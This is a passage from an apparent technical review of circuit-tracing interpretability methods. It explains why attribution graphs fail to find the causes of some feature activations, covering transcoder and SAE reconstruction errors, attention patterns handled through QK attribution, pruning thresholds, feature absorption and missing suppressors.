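This is direct evidence that transcoder errors matter, but it doesn't show how much information they contain on a normal run. Once the first reconstruction is slightly wrong, the next layer's features receive an input unlike those in their training data, and their reconstruction gets worse. Some of the failures come from this accumulation, not from the contents of any one error vector.

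*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found a similar pattern in image models. Performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced all layers at all positions. The paper interprets this as evidence that the early computations on image patches are hard to replace. Accumulated errors would also explain the drop, and replacing only early layers could help distinguish the two explanations. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders gave similar results, which suggests that the advantage of cross-layer transcoders in graph scores does not always lead to better performance when transcoders replace the model's layers.

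### How common are orphan activations?

There does not seem to be a published figure for how often a strongly active feature lacks identifiable parents. Completeness and replacement scores describe whole graphs, and very different graphs can have the same scores. Suppose completeness is 0.80. Every node might get 20% of its input from errors. No feature would then lack parents because of errors, but the share of the computation that can be traced would shrink with each step back. Alternatively, a fifth of the nodes, by weight, might get all their input from errors while the rest get none. Tracing would then stop at those nodes and lose nothing to errors elsewhere.

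Completeness scores limit how much of the weight can belong to nodes that get at least half of their input from errors. A completeness of 0.80 means that the weighted average error share is 20%. These nodes can then make up at most 40% of the weight, because half of 40% already accounts for the full 20%. With a completeness of 0.95, the limit is 10%. The true figure could be anywhere between zero and the limit.

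This limit weights nodes by their influence on the output, so it doesn't bound the number of orphan features. A graph can contain many features that fire strongly but barely affect the prediction. The limit also doesn't cover features whose known inputs are too small or too varied to explain anything. To measure the rate of orphan features, researchers would have to fix both cut-offs in the definition of an orphan and count features over a representative set of prompts.

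An average can also hide prompts on which tracing fails completely, as it did for the scrambled request. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when a large proportion of its influence starts at error nodes. A researcher with an orphan feature should therefore check the error share for that feature on that prompt. If the share is high, a good average score for the dictionary is weak evidence that the trace is reliable.

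### What SAE errors contain

The most detailed study of dictionary errors concerns SAEs, not transcoders. In their 2024 paper, Engels and colleagues examined 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, fitted linear maps on 150,000 of them and tested the maps on the rest. If M is the matrix that best predicts the SAE's error, error(x), from the activation x itself, the error splits into two parts:

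linear error = Mx

nonlinear error = error(x) − Mx

The parts are named only for whether a linear map can predict them from the activation x. The linear part may consist largely of missing features, since a linear map should often be able to extract a concept from x if the model represents that concept as a direction.

The size of the SAE's error on a given token was easier to predict than its direction, which reflects what the SAE missed. A linear function of x explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error, but only 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself. The size was least predictable in the first few and last few layers.

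The linear map must do more than correct reconstructions that are too short. SAEs tend to understate how strongly features fire, and those for Gemma produced reconstructions about 10% shorter than the originals. If the map corrected only this shortening, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity near 1. The cosine was about 0.5, which still leaves a sizeable component along x. In circuit tracing, a similar component could make an error node seem more mysterious than it is, since some of its content would be more of the concepts that the active features already represent.

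### Would a larger dictionary remove the errors?

Engels and colleagues found that widening the SAEs in the middle layers reduced only the linear error. If this trend continues, wider dictionaries will keep recovering missing features but will not reduce the nonlinear error. They also extrapolate that some linear error would remain at very large widths. In several other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the SAEs grew, so it may not have a constant floor everywhere.

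Allowing more features to be active at once reduced the nonlinear error, but an explanation with more active features is harder to read.

Large and small SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens. For a group of SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a constant multiple of a small SAE's error on each token predicted the size of a larger SAE's error well. If transcoders behave the same way, a prompt whose graph consists mostly of error nodes will remain hard to trace with a moderately larger dictionary. This would limit progress on cases like the scrambled request, where tracing most needs improvement.

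To see whether the two parts differ, Engels and colleagues took one SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of that part's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. To estimate how well people might understand the new features, they had a language model describe each feature from the passages where it fired most, then use the description to predict whether the feature would fire on other passages. The predictions were about five percentage points worse for features from the nonlinear error.

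Both differences point in the expected direction, but they are small. An SAE reconstructed less than half of the linear error's variance, even though this part supposedly consists of missing features. Another test gives stronger evidence of a real difference. Engels and colleagues reasoned that if a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features of x, a linear function of x should predict its squared length. This worked almost perfectly for x, fairly well for the linear error and notably less well for the nonlinear error. The nonlinear error is thus unlikely to be just a sparse sum of features that a bigger SAE would find, but what it does consist of remains unclear.

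An SAE chooses its active features in a single quick step. Replacing this step with a slower search for the best combination of the same number of features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5%, but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Poor feature selection is therefore not the main source of the nonlinear error.

Engels and colleagues got a more promising result for tracing by looking at earlier parts of the model. The residual stream after layer 20 is the sum of the stream after layer 19 and the outputs of layer 20's attention and MLP. SAE reconstructions of these components predicted 6% to 10% of the variance in the error at layer 20. Circuit tracers could in principle use such predictions to give an error node some incoming edges from known features, but most of the error would still have no identified source.

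### Are the errors unusually important?

An error could be small and still contain exactly what the model needs for its next step. Wes Gurnee raised this worry in a 2024 post, *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*. According to Engels and colleagues, he found that replacing the true activation with an SAE's reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than a random change of the same size. SAEs seemed to be selectively losing important information.

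Later in 2024, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, and then Daniel Lee and Heimersheim, questioned the comparison. They replaced the random change with one along the difference between two real activations. Engels and colleagues report that the SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful when compared with this change.

The choice of baseline matters because a model responds more to some directions than to others. Ameisen and colleagues note that the random directions in their own perturbation tests may fall in relatively inactive dimensions. A change of the same size along a direction that distinguishes real texts is more likely to affect something the model uses. The follow-up work therefore removes the reason to think SAE errors are pathological, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. An SAE error that has about as much effect as an ordinary difference between activations probably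 lies in directions that later layers use.

This fits the earlier finding that restoring either part of the error improves predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, although the linear part may have helped slightly more than expected.

However, the proportional result is based on average loss, so it can't show what errors contributed to a given orphan activation. An error may have a typical effect over thousands of tokens and still determine whether one particular feature crosses its threshold.

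### From SAE errors to error nodes

Transcoder errors may differ in content from SAE errors, because a transcoder has to approximate the MLP's computation rather than just reconstruct an activation. A transcoder might have the right decoder direction for a concept and still produce an error because its encoder can't compute from a single weighted sum of the MLP's input when the concept should appear. The SAE results don't measure how often this happens.

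The split into linear and nonlinear error would also need a new definition. Researchers predict an SAE's error from the vector it reconstructs, but they could predict a transcoder's error from either the MLP's output or its input, and the results would mean different things. An error predictable from the output would suggest that the transcoder is missing output directions. If a linear map could also predict the error from the input, the transcoder would have missed a linear part of the MLP's computation. The analysis is harder still for a CLT, because its reconstruction at one layer combines features from all earlier layers.

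Ameisen and colleagues compared the local replacement model with the original model by making the same change to both and tracking its effects through later layers. They kept attention patterns fixed in both. The original model recomputes its MLP outputs after the change, while the local replacement model reuses the transcoder errors from before the change. Apart from the effect of fixed normalisation, a discrepancy between the two therefore shows how much the errors would have changed.

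One layer after the change, its effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancy grew considerably over the following layers. The effects diverged much more in size than in direction, which Ameisen and colleagues suspect is due to the fixed normalisation. The difference in direction is harder to explain that way and suggests that the errors change considerably in response to upstream changes.

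Steering experiments by Ameisen and colleagues also give a hint about what error nodes contain. To change a model's prediction, the researchers often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its original activation, because setting it to zero was not enough. They suspect that changing the features captures only part of the underlying mechanism. Error nodes may carry some of the same information as the features, so that a concept survives when its features are off. If so, an orphan feature that gets most of its input from errors may have a familiar cause, such as a concept that other active features already represent on the same prompt. But features that weren't steered could also carry the concept, and an unusually large change could affect the output for unrelated reasons, so the steering results alone can't establish what an error node contains.

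## When does the missing cause lie in attention?

Even a graph without error nodes would leave part of the computation unexplained, because circuit tracing treats attention patterns as constants. An edge between two token positions includes the weight a head gave to the earlier position, but no node represents the reasons for that weight. In the invented example of an edge, lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.05 would have cut the early word's contribution from 1.2 to 0.12.

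The error share can't reveal this gap, because labelled features may supply all of a feature's input even when the most important step is missing. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which the omission made their graphs "essentially useless", and describe two in detail.

### Two graphs that miss the main step

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph contains direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier name to "say Sally" features and to the output. These edges correctly show that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt, but they don't explain why it copied that word and not another.

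Research on very small transformers found that some heads, called induction heads, attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and then "Aunt" again, an earlier head must first mark "Sally" as the word after "Aunt" so that the induction head can find it from the second "Aunt". The mark affects the output mainly by changing where the induction head attends. When attention is frozen, the graph has no edge for that effect, so pruning is likely to remove the feature that holds the mark.

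The second prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature active on the tokens that follow "(B)", and to the token "B" itself. It does not show how the model picked out 1945 as the right year.

Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to fire on the correct option of a multiple-choice question, and interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. They conjectured that a head at the answer position attends to the option with an active "correct answer" feature and copies its letter, but they could not check this with their graphs. They also considered that the model might attach a shared label to "B" and "1945" and use it to attend directly to the letter.

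### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, presented a way to trace attention patterns as well. A head first computes a score for each position it could attend to. The score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the query position q, which receives information, and the key position k, which may supply it:

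score(q, k) = x(q)ᵀ W_QK x(k)

W_QK is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. (Models usually also divide the score by a constant, which makes no difference here.) An SAE trained on the residual stream writes each of the two vectors as a sum of feature terms aᵢvᵢ, a constant b and an error ε. The score is linear in each vector separately, so substituting these sums and multiplying out gives

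score(q, k) = sum over all i and j of aᵢaⱼ(vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms with b + terms with ε

Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution. Each term in the first sum belongs to one feature at the query position and one at the key position. It is positive if the pair makes the head more likely to attend to the key position and negative if the pair makes it less likely to. All the terms add up to the score. If the model normalises the residual stream first, one has to apply a linearised version of that step to each feature vector.

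With 100 active features at each position, there are 102 components on each side and so 10,404 pairs. Of these, 10,000 pair one feature with another and 203 involve an error. Researchers sort the pairs by size and examine the largest ones.

The head then turns scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total over all positions. Suppose a head has only two options to attend to, with these invented scores:

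| Query side × key side | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| "Need an answer" × "correct answer" | 0 | +3 |
| Constant × "correct answer" | 0 | +1 |
| "Need an answer" × constant | +2 | +2 |
| Pairs that involve an error | +1 | +1 |
| Score | 3 | 7 |

The difference of 4 gives option B about 98% of the attention. The third row is the same for both options, so it has no effect on the choice between them. This is generally true of pairs that involve the key-side constant, ignoring normalisation and position effects. A pair can therefore rank high in the list for one position and still have no effect on where the head attends.

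The error pairs in the last row also cancel in this example, but if they had contributed +5 at one position and nothing at the other, they could have decided where the head attended. QK attribution can therefore end at reconstruction errors, just as an ordinary trace can, and leave a feature without a traceable cause.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

Explaining attention scores is useful only if one knows which heads matter for a given edge. Each edge in a transcoder graph combines every route through attention between two features, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. If five layers of 16 heads lie between two features, and a route can pass through one head in each layer or skip the layer, there are 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, combinations, before counting the positions a route could pass through.

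Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention. They train SAEs on the residual stream and draw edges between features in adjacent layers. Each edge then has a part that goes through attention, a part that goes through the MLP and a part that the residual stream simply carries forward. For a source feature s at position pₛ and a target t at position pₜ, head h contributes

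loading(h) = aₛaₜ(vₜᵀ O_h V_h vₛ) · attention_h(pₛ, pₜ)

where V_h and O_h are the two matrices of the head's OV circuit. This amount is the head loading, and the loadings of all heads in the layer add up to the attention part of the edge. A researcher who wants to explain an edge finds the heads with the highest loadings, then reads the QK attributions for those heads at those two positions.

Kamath and colleagues had also tried dictionaries that reconstruct the output of each attention layer, but the errors accumulated in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the attributions. SAEs on the residual stream probably reduce this problem because they reconstruct the whole stream afresh at each layer. However, they don't replace the MLP as transcoders do, so an edge through an MLP is now a linear approximation that may be accurate only close to the prompt under study.

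The loading formula also uses the target's decoder vector where a transcoder edge uses its encoder vector. Incoming edges therefore don't add up to the target's pre-activation, and an error share computed from such a graph isn't directly comparable with one from a transcoder graph.

### The two prompts revisited

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to "say Sally". The QK attributions for these heads suggested two overlapping rules, one for attending to names in general and another for names of aunts and uncles.

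To test this, they selected 3–10% of the model's heads by their loadings and reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only in those heads' attention-score computations. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. Because the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it, this supports the idea that the cause lay in where they attended. They may have had to change this many heads because later heads compensate for earlier ones.

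"Sally" acquired its mark through another group of heads, which moved information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". They did so mainly because "first name" features at the query position matched features for a title before a name at the key position. In a longer version with "Aunt Mary Sue", two matches contributed independently to the final step. "Mary" at the query position matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and "name of aunt/uncle" features matched each other. So even in a simple case of copying, it can be wrong to look for a single feature that caused the head to attend.

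For the multiple-choice question, the attributions agreed with the earlier conjecture. The query-side constant gave the main heads a general tendency to attend to "correct answer" features, and this tendency was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and, in some runs, also adding them to option A or C. They report that the results supported the mechanism.

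They then asked what had made the "correct answer" features fire. The graph showed input from features for 1945 as the end of the war, active on the same token, and from features for the end of World War II, active in the question. But error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens, and the researchers could not work out the mechanism in more detail. They had traced the attention pattern to the "correct answer" features, but could only partly trace what activated those features. The model compares the option with the question at this step, so the graph still doesn't explain how it recognised the right answer.

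Other evidence suggests that this account of multiple choice is too narrow. A LessWrong post, *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, compares prompts that put the question first with prompts that put the options first. In the second format, activations on the option tokens can't depend on which answer is right, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and the question comes later. A model that still answers correctly must be using some other mechanism. The post concedes that models may use a "correct answer" feature in specific cases. Its experiments covered only Llama 3 models and relied on a list of heads with direct effects on the output, so it doesn't contradict what Kamath and colleagues found in Haiku on a question-first prompt.

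*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026), which describes a tool for studying attention heads, examined one of the answer-selecting heads on a broad sample of text. None of the passages on which the head was most active were multiple-choice questions. It seemed to match content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to use such content, for example in dialogue or sentiment classification. The match depended on different features in each setting. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that these are all one general behavior, but they don't have a description precise enough to test on every example.

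A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows that reconstruction errors can affect QK attributions too. The researchers used 129 two-option questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, although the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. Features related to harm and refusal lowered the heads' attention scores for the right option. Weakening a single query-side feature brought accuracy back to 93%, which is good evidence that this feature was a major cause. But errors also interacted with it in ways the researchers could not fully explain.

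### Features whose parents do not explain them

On some prompts, attention determines whether a feature fires at all. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked to confirm that a banana is yellow and "No" when the prompt has "red" instead. Kamath and colleagues traced "Yes" to a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" to one for discordant statements. Each feature was active only on its own prompt.

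The "plausible properties" and "discordant statements" features both received strong input from features on the word "banana", many of them fairly generic noun features. The inputs differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained why one set would activate "plausible properties" and the other "discordant statements". Someone tracing either feature in an ordinary attribution graph would find labelled parents but still not know why it had fired.

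The difference lay in which heads carried the edges. One group of heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and another did so when they didn't. In the QK attributions, a yellow feature paired with banana features raised the first group's attention scores and lowered the second's, while a red feature did the reverse. Kamath and colleagues then strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the query-side input to these heads on the yellow prompt. The first group attended less to "banana", the second group attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

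The same heads seemed to distinguish correct from incorrect sums, such as 18+5=23 and 18+6=23. The researchers didn't find clear evidence in either case that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one in the prompt. A search for an intermediate feature such as "the answer should be 23" could therefore have failed because the model didn't compute it.

A feature can also seem to have no cause when it fires on a token unrelated to its meaning. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The feature pair that contributed most to the attention score was an Ivory Coast feature on "Ivory" and a Zambia feature on "a". Viewed alone, the Zambia feature would seem to have no upstream cause, but an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and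 written Zambia features at the position of "a".

The later head tends to attend between places that don't belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced its attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. An ordinary graph can show how the Zambia feature reached "a", because the earlier head's OV circuit carried it there. Only QK attribution can show how that feature affected the later head's attention.

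### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all other positions. In the invented example, option B had a score of 7 and received 98% of the attention. If option A's score rose from 3 to 7, option B would receive only 50%, even though no term in its own score had changed. The cause would be at option A's position, so a researcher who looked only at option B would miss it.

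Kamath and colleagues can compute positive and negative attributions for every position, but have no automatic way to find the negative effects that matter. The method in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) had a related difficulty because it followed only positive contributions to attention scores, and negative ones proved important for determining when a head did not attend strongly to any one token. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score. They would not see such a rule because they study one pair of positions at a time.

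Positional information is another weak point. Many models use rotary embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors according to their positions. The distance between two features can therefore change how much they contribute to the attention score, and nothing in the residual stream accounts for the difference. If a story mentioned two aunts, the model might need to pick the more recent one, but Kamath and colleagues did not study how it would do this.

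An attribution for one prompt may also not reveal the rule that the head follows. Luger and colleagues examined an early head that links the two tokens into which the tokenizer splits a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions paired the expected features. But when the researchers tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit they could not see in any single example.

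### Does replacing attention reduce the untraced share?

Transcoders made MLPs traceable by replacing them with sparse features, and an obvious next step is to do the same for attention. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe several attempts made at Anthropic, which they present as preliminary. In the most ambitious, they trained an attention layer with many simple heads to reproduce the output of a real layer. Some of the simple heads were interpretable, but the team could not solve the problems that arose in training.

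Multi-token transcoders worked better. They compute each feature at one position and move it to others using that feature's own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. This suggests that models spread some attention behaviors over several heads, so the explanation for one head may be only part of the cause. But these transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model, so they cannot explain those patterns. SAEs trained on attention outputs have the same limitation, and the features they added to graphs were often easy to guess from a graph without them.

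To explain the attention patterns themselves, Jermyn and colleagues trained matched pairs of features, one for queries and one for keys. Each feature had one dimension, and they struggled to reproduce the original patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand features for induction accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others they added. They suspected that a pattern may not break down into a manageable number of one-dimensional parts. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by dividing the space in which queries and keys interact into interpretable parts that can each have a few dimensions.

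The OpenMOSS group has gone further towards a full replacement. Its method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), trains sparse attention units with their own QK circuits. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could build graphs of Qwen3-1.7B from these units and transcoders, a combination OpenMOSS calls a complete replacement model. For each attention unit, the graph lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attending from one position to another. This makes QK tracing available on an open model. Luger and colleagues caution that Lorsa's QK circuits still have many dimensions, which makes them hard to interpret. They also write that researchers do not yet know how to do for attention what transcoders do for MLPs.

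Lin and colleagues' announcement gives no completeness or replacement scores, and nobody seems to have published a comparison showing that a sparse replacement for attention lowers the share of influence that comes from errors. There is some reason to expect a replacement to raise that share. A transcoder graph uses the original attention patterns and OV circuits, so attention contributes no reconstruction error of its own. A learned replacement does introduce errors. It also adds nodes, which lengthens paths and gives a backward walk more chances to end at an error. A graph that explains attention could therefore score worse than one that leaves it unexplained, yet help a researcher understand more about why the model gave its answer.

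Another option is to change the model so that its attention is easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a finished model further so that most attention connections have no effect. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key-query position pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original GPT-2 to account for 90% of an average edge's attribution. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads did what had taken more than forty, and computing a graph took minutes instead of hours.

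With so few heads, a researcher can realistically read the QK attributions for each one. But an edge carried by only five heads can still start at an error node. The retrained model may also use different mechanisms from the original, in which case finding the cause of a feature's activation in one would not establish its cause in the other.

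## When do pruning, inactive features or a missing link hide the cause?

A feature's causes can be hidden even when the dictionary represents them well. Researchers prune most of an attribution graph before reading it, and even the full graph omits every feature that was inactive on the prompt. Switching off a feature can also fail to reveal that it is a cause if something else produces the same effect.

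### Pruning by influence on the output

Ameisen and colleagues prune nodes first and then edges. Both steps use the matrix of path strengths from the calculation of indirect error shares, B = A + A² + A³ + …, where A holds the rescaled absolute edge weights. Edges only run forwards, so high enough powers of A are zero and the sum is finite. Multiplying I + A + A² + … by (I − A) gives the identity matrix I, and therefore

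B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A node's influence is its entry in the output's row of B. If the graph has several candidate output tokens, the researchers average their rows, weighted by each token's probability. (Their printed pseudocode multiplies B by these weights on the wrong side, which would give every node zero influence, but their text describes the calculation correctly.) Influence is the chance that the random walk backwards from the output visits the node.

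The algorithm keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence. It then rescales the remaining edges, multiplies each by the influence of its target, and keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for about 98% of the total. With these settings, a pruned graph typically has a tenth of the original nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

Ameisen and colleagues call their pruning thresholds arbitrary, and other papers prune by different rules. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* keeps 95% of the edge influence, while *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* drops every edge below a fixed size. The same feature may therefore have visible parents in one graph and none in another.

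Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of the node threshold on an acronym prompt about an invented "International Advanced Security Group":

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruned nodes count as errors in these scores. All four graphs use the same dictionary, so pruning alone causes the drop from 0.87 to 0.58. The weighted average share of a node's input without a visible source rises from 13% to 42%.

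Because the pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output, it can keep a feature and remove that feature's causes. Suppose feature F has an influence of 0.04 and gets 60% of its input from feature P and 40% from feature Q. If P and Q affect the output only through F, their influences are 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 and 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016. With a cutoff of 0.03, the algorithm keeps F but removes P and Q, so F appears to have no upstream cause even though its error share is zero. A feature that affects the output only through F can't have more influence than F, so features just above the cutoff are especially likely to lose their causes.

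Pruning can also make a feature look better explained than it is. In the published pseudocode, the second step rescales the surviving edges into each node so that they sum to 1. A parent that supplied 5% of the original input would then seem to supply all of it if it were the only parent left.

Checking the original edge weights reveals both problems. If the sum of those weights and the constant c(t) differs from the feature's pre-activation, the difference is removed input. Restarting the trace from F, with F treated as the output, fixes this. P and Q then have influences of 0.6 and 0.4, so both stay in the graph. A researcher who has saved the full graph only needs to repeat the influence calculation. Otherwise, one backward pass recovers the edges into F, and further passes recover the edges into its ancestors.

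For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes compute only part of the graph. They start at the output, compute the incoming edges of the most influential features found so far, and repeat this until they have explored a set number of nodes. Features they have found but not explored count as errors. Such a feature has no incoming edges, like an error node, but only because they haven't run the backward pass for it. Mazur and colleagues keep such features separate in truncation-error nodes. However, their method drops the combined truncation error at a group of positions if it falls below a threshold, so the edges may not quite add up to the pre-activation.

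### Causes spread over many features

Restarting the trace helps less when a feature has hundreds of parents with small effects. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) measured how much of a model's behavior a small set of CLT features can reproduce. One of the tasks was indirect object identification, in which a model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers estimated each feature's effect on the answer, kept only the features with the largest effects, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained.

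On Llama-3.2-1B, the top 50 features recovered 27% of the preference on average, the top 100 recovered 34% and the top 200 recovered 43%. On Gemma-2 2B, the top 200 recovered 55%, though this varied widely between prompts. Yet the researchers needed about 4,000 randomly chosen active features to match the top 100 on another measure, the difference between the two models' output probabilities. So a small group of features has far more effect than the rest, but many weaker features probably matter too. Reconstruction errors may account for some of the missing preference. A single feature may also have fewer important causes than an output does.

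When the cause is diffuse, as in the earlier example of 900 small inputs, the error share is low but no known feature has a large edge to the target. Researchers should group related features before pruning, because pruning may otherwise remove every feature in a group that collectively supplies most of the input.

Ranking features one by one also misses those that matter mainly in combination. Chen and colleagues measure this with

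synergy(f, g) = M(f and g) − M(f) − M(g)

where M is how much of the original behavior returns when the researchers restore the features in brackets. A feature for tokens starting with J fell just below their cut on Llama. It had a positive synergy of about 0.16 with a later feature for given names, so restoring both had more effect than the separate results would suggest. Chen and colleagues think the model uses the initial letter to strengthen its recognition of a name. With this correction, their method kept the J feature.

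### Broken chains

A trace can also stop because the dictionary lacks a feature for one step. Ameisen and colleagues call this chain-breaking. It is a particular risk where a model amplifies the same information in layer after layer, as in the sequence of Copenhagen features that led to Denmark in their per-layer graph.

Suppose a Copenhagen feature at layer 5 contributes 1 unit to a similar feature at layer 7. The MLP at layer 6 responds to the same signal and contributes another 3 units, but the dictionary has no Copenhagen feature at layer 6. In the graph, those 3 units, or 75% of the layer-7 feature's input, come from an error node. The layer-5 feature caused the MLP to add them, but the error node has no incoming edges, so only 25% of the input can be traced to the layer-5 feature.

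In a broken chain of this kind, most of the missing input comes from errors at one or two layers, and features for the same concept are active before and after the gap. The error vector should also point partly in the same direction as those features' decoder vectors. A researcher can then test for a broken chain by switching off the layer-5 feature in the original model and letting the layer-6 MLP respond. If the error continued the chain, the layer-7 feature should lose up to about 4 units, whereas the graph predicts a loss of 1.

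CLTs reduce the risk because one feature can write to many later layers, which leaves fewer links to miss. But a CLT graph may still leave out steps that the model takes, as in the Copenhagen example.

### Holes left by feature absorption

Even if the dictionary has a feature for the missing concept, that feature may not activate on a prompt where it should. One reason is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

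Sparsity training encourages this. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "elephant" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, v₁ and v₂. Text about a cat contains v₁, and text about an elephant contains v₁ + v₂. A dictionary could learn one feature for each direction, both of which would fire for elephants. Alternatively, it could learn these two features:

- an "animal" feature with encoder v₁ − v₂ and decoder v₁;
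- an "elephant" feature with encoder v₂ and decoder v₁ + v₂.

For a cat, the "animal" feature has a pre-activation of 1 and correctly writes v₁. For an elephant, the "animal" feature's pre-activation is (v₁ − v₂) · (v₁ + v₂) = 0, so it stays off. Only the "elephant" feature fires, and it writes both v₁ and v₂. This reconstruction is as accurate as one with two active features, so a penalty on activity favours it.

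Suppose a later feature reads v₁. With absorption, the "elephant" feature contributes 1 unit to it in place of the "animal" feature, so the trace continues but reaches a more specific parent than expected. If the "elephant" feature wrote only 0.4v₁ + v₂, it would contribute 0.4 units and an error node would contribute the remaining 0.6.

A feature's upstream parent may be hard to recognise when it replaces the one a researcher expects. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues found an SAE feature that fires on tokens starting with S but not on "short". If a feature labelled "short" absorbed the letter information on that token, it could be the parent of a feature that promotes the letter S, and a researcher might dismiss it as irrelevant.

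One can detect absorption by replacing the word with similar ones and checking whether the general feature activates. If it does, comparing its decoder vector with those of the features active on the original word may show which one replaced it. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that dictionaries designed to hold both general and specific features may reduce absorption.

### Features that nothing suppressed

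Sometimes a feature fires because another feature is inactive. An attribution graph cannot show this, because an edge's value is the source's activation times a weight, and an inactive source has an activation of zero. Restoring pruned edges or improving the dictionary would not change that.

In Anthropic's companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model is asked which sport "Michael Batkin" plays and apologises that it can't find a record of him. Some "can't answer" features promote this reply, and they get much of their input from features that fire on almost any chat-formatted prompt. Features for unfamiliar names contribute too, but these features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

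Suppose the chat features contribute +6 to a "can't answer" feature with a threshold of 2. On the Jordan prompt, features for known people contribute −5, so the pre-activation is 1 and the "can't answer" feature stays off. On the Batkin prompt, nothing offsets the +6, so the feature fires. A trace on the Batkin prompt correctly finds the chat features, but they are active on both prompts and do not explain why the model refused only one question. A default-on feature could have even fewer parents if a large positive bias kept it active.

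To test the account, the companion study strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport. When the study weakened them on the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But the circuit is probably incomplete, because the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the Jordan question.

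Earlier work supports the general idea. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found SAE features for known and unknown entities that could make a model refuse to answer questions about familiar people or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. These features also disrupted attention heads that normally carry facts about a person to the final token. A second reason an ordinary graph would not show this kind of suppression is that it treats attention patterns as fixed.

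### Comparing pairs of prompts

The natural remedy for a missing suppressor is to compare two similar prompts, one on which the target feature fires and one on which it does not. Ameisen and colleagues call these contrastive pairs. They look for features active on at least one prompt of the pair, and they can add a silent feature to a graph once they suspect it matters. The difference in the target's pre-activation is then

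h₁(t) − h₂(t) = sum over s of [A₁(s→t) − A₂(s→t)] + c₁(t) − c₂(t)

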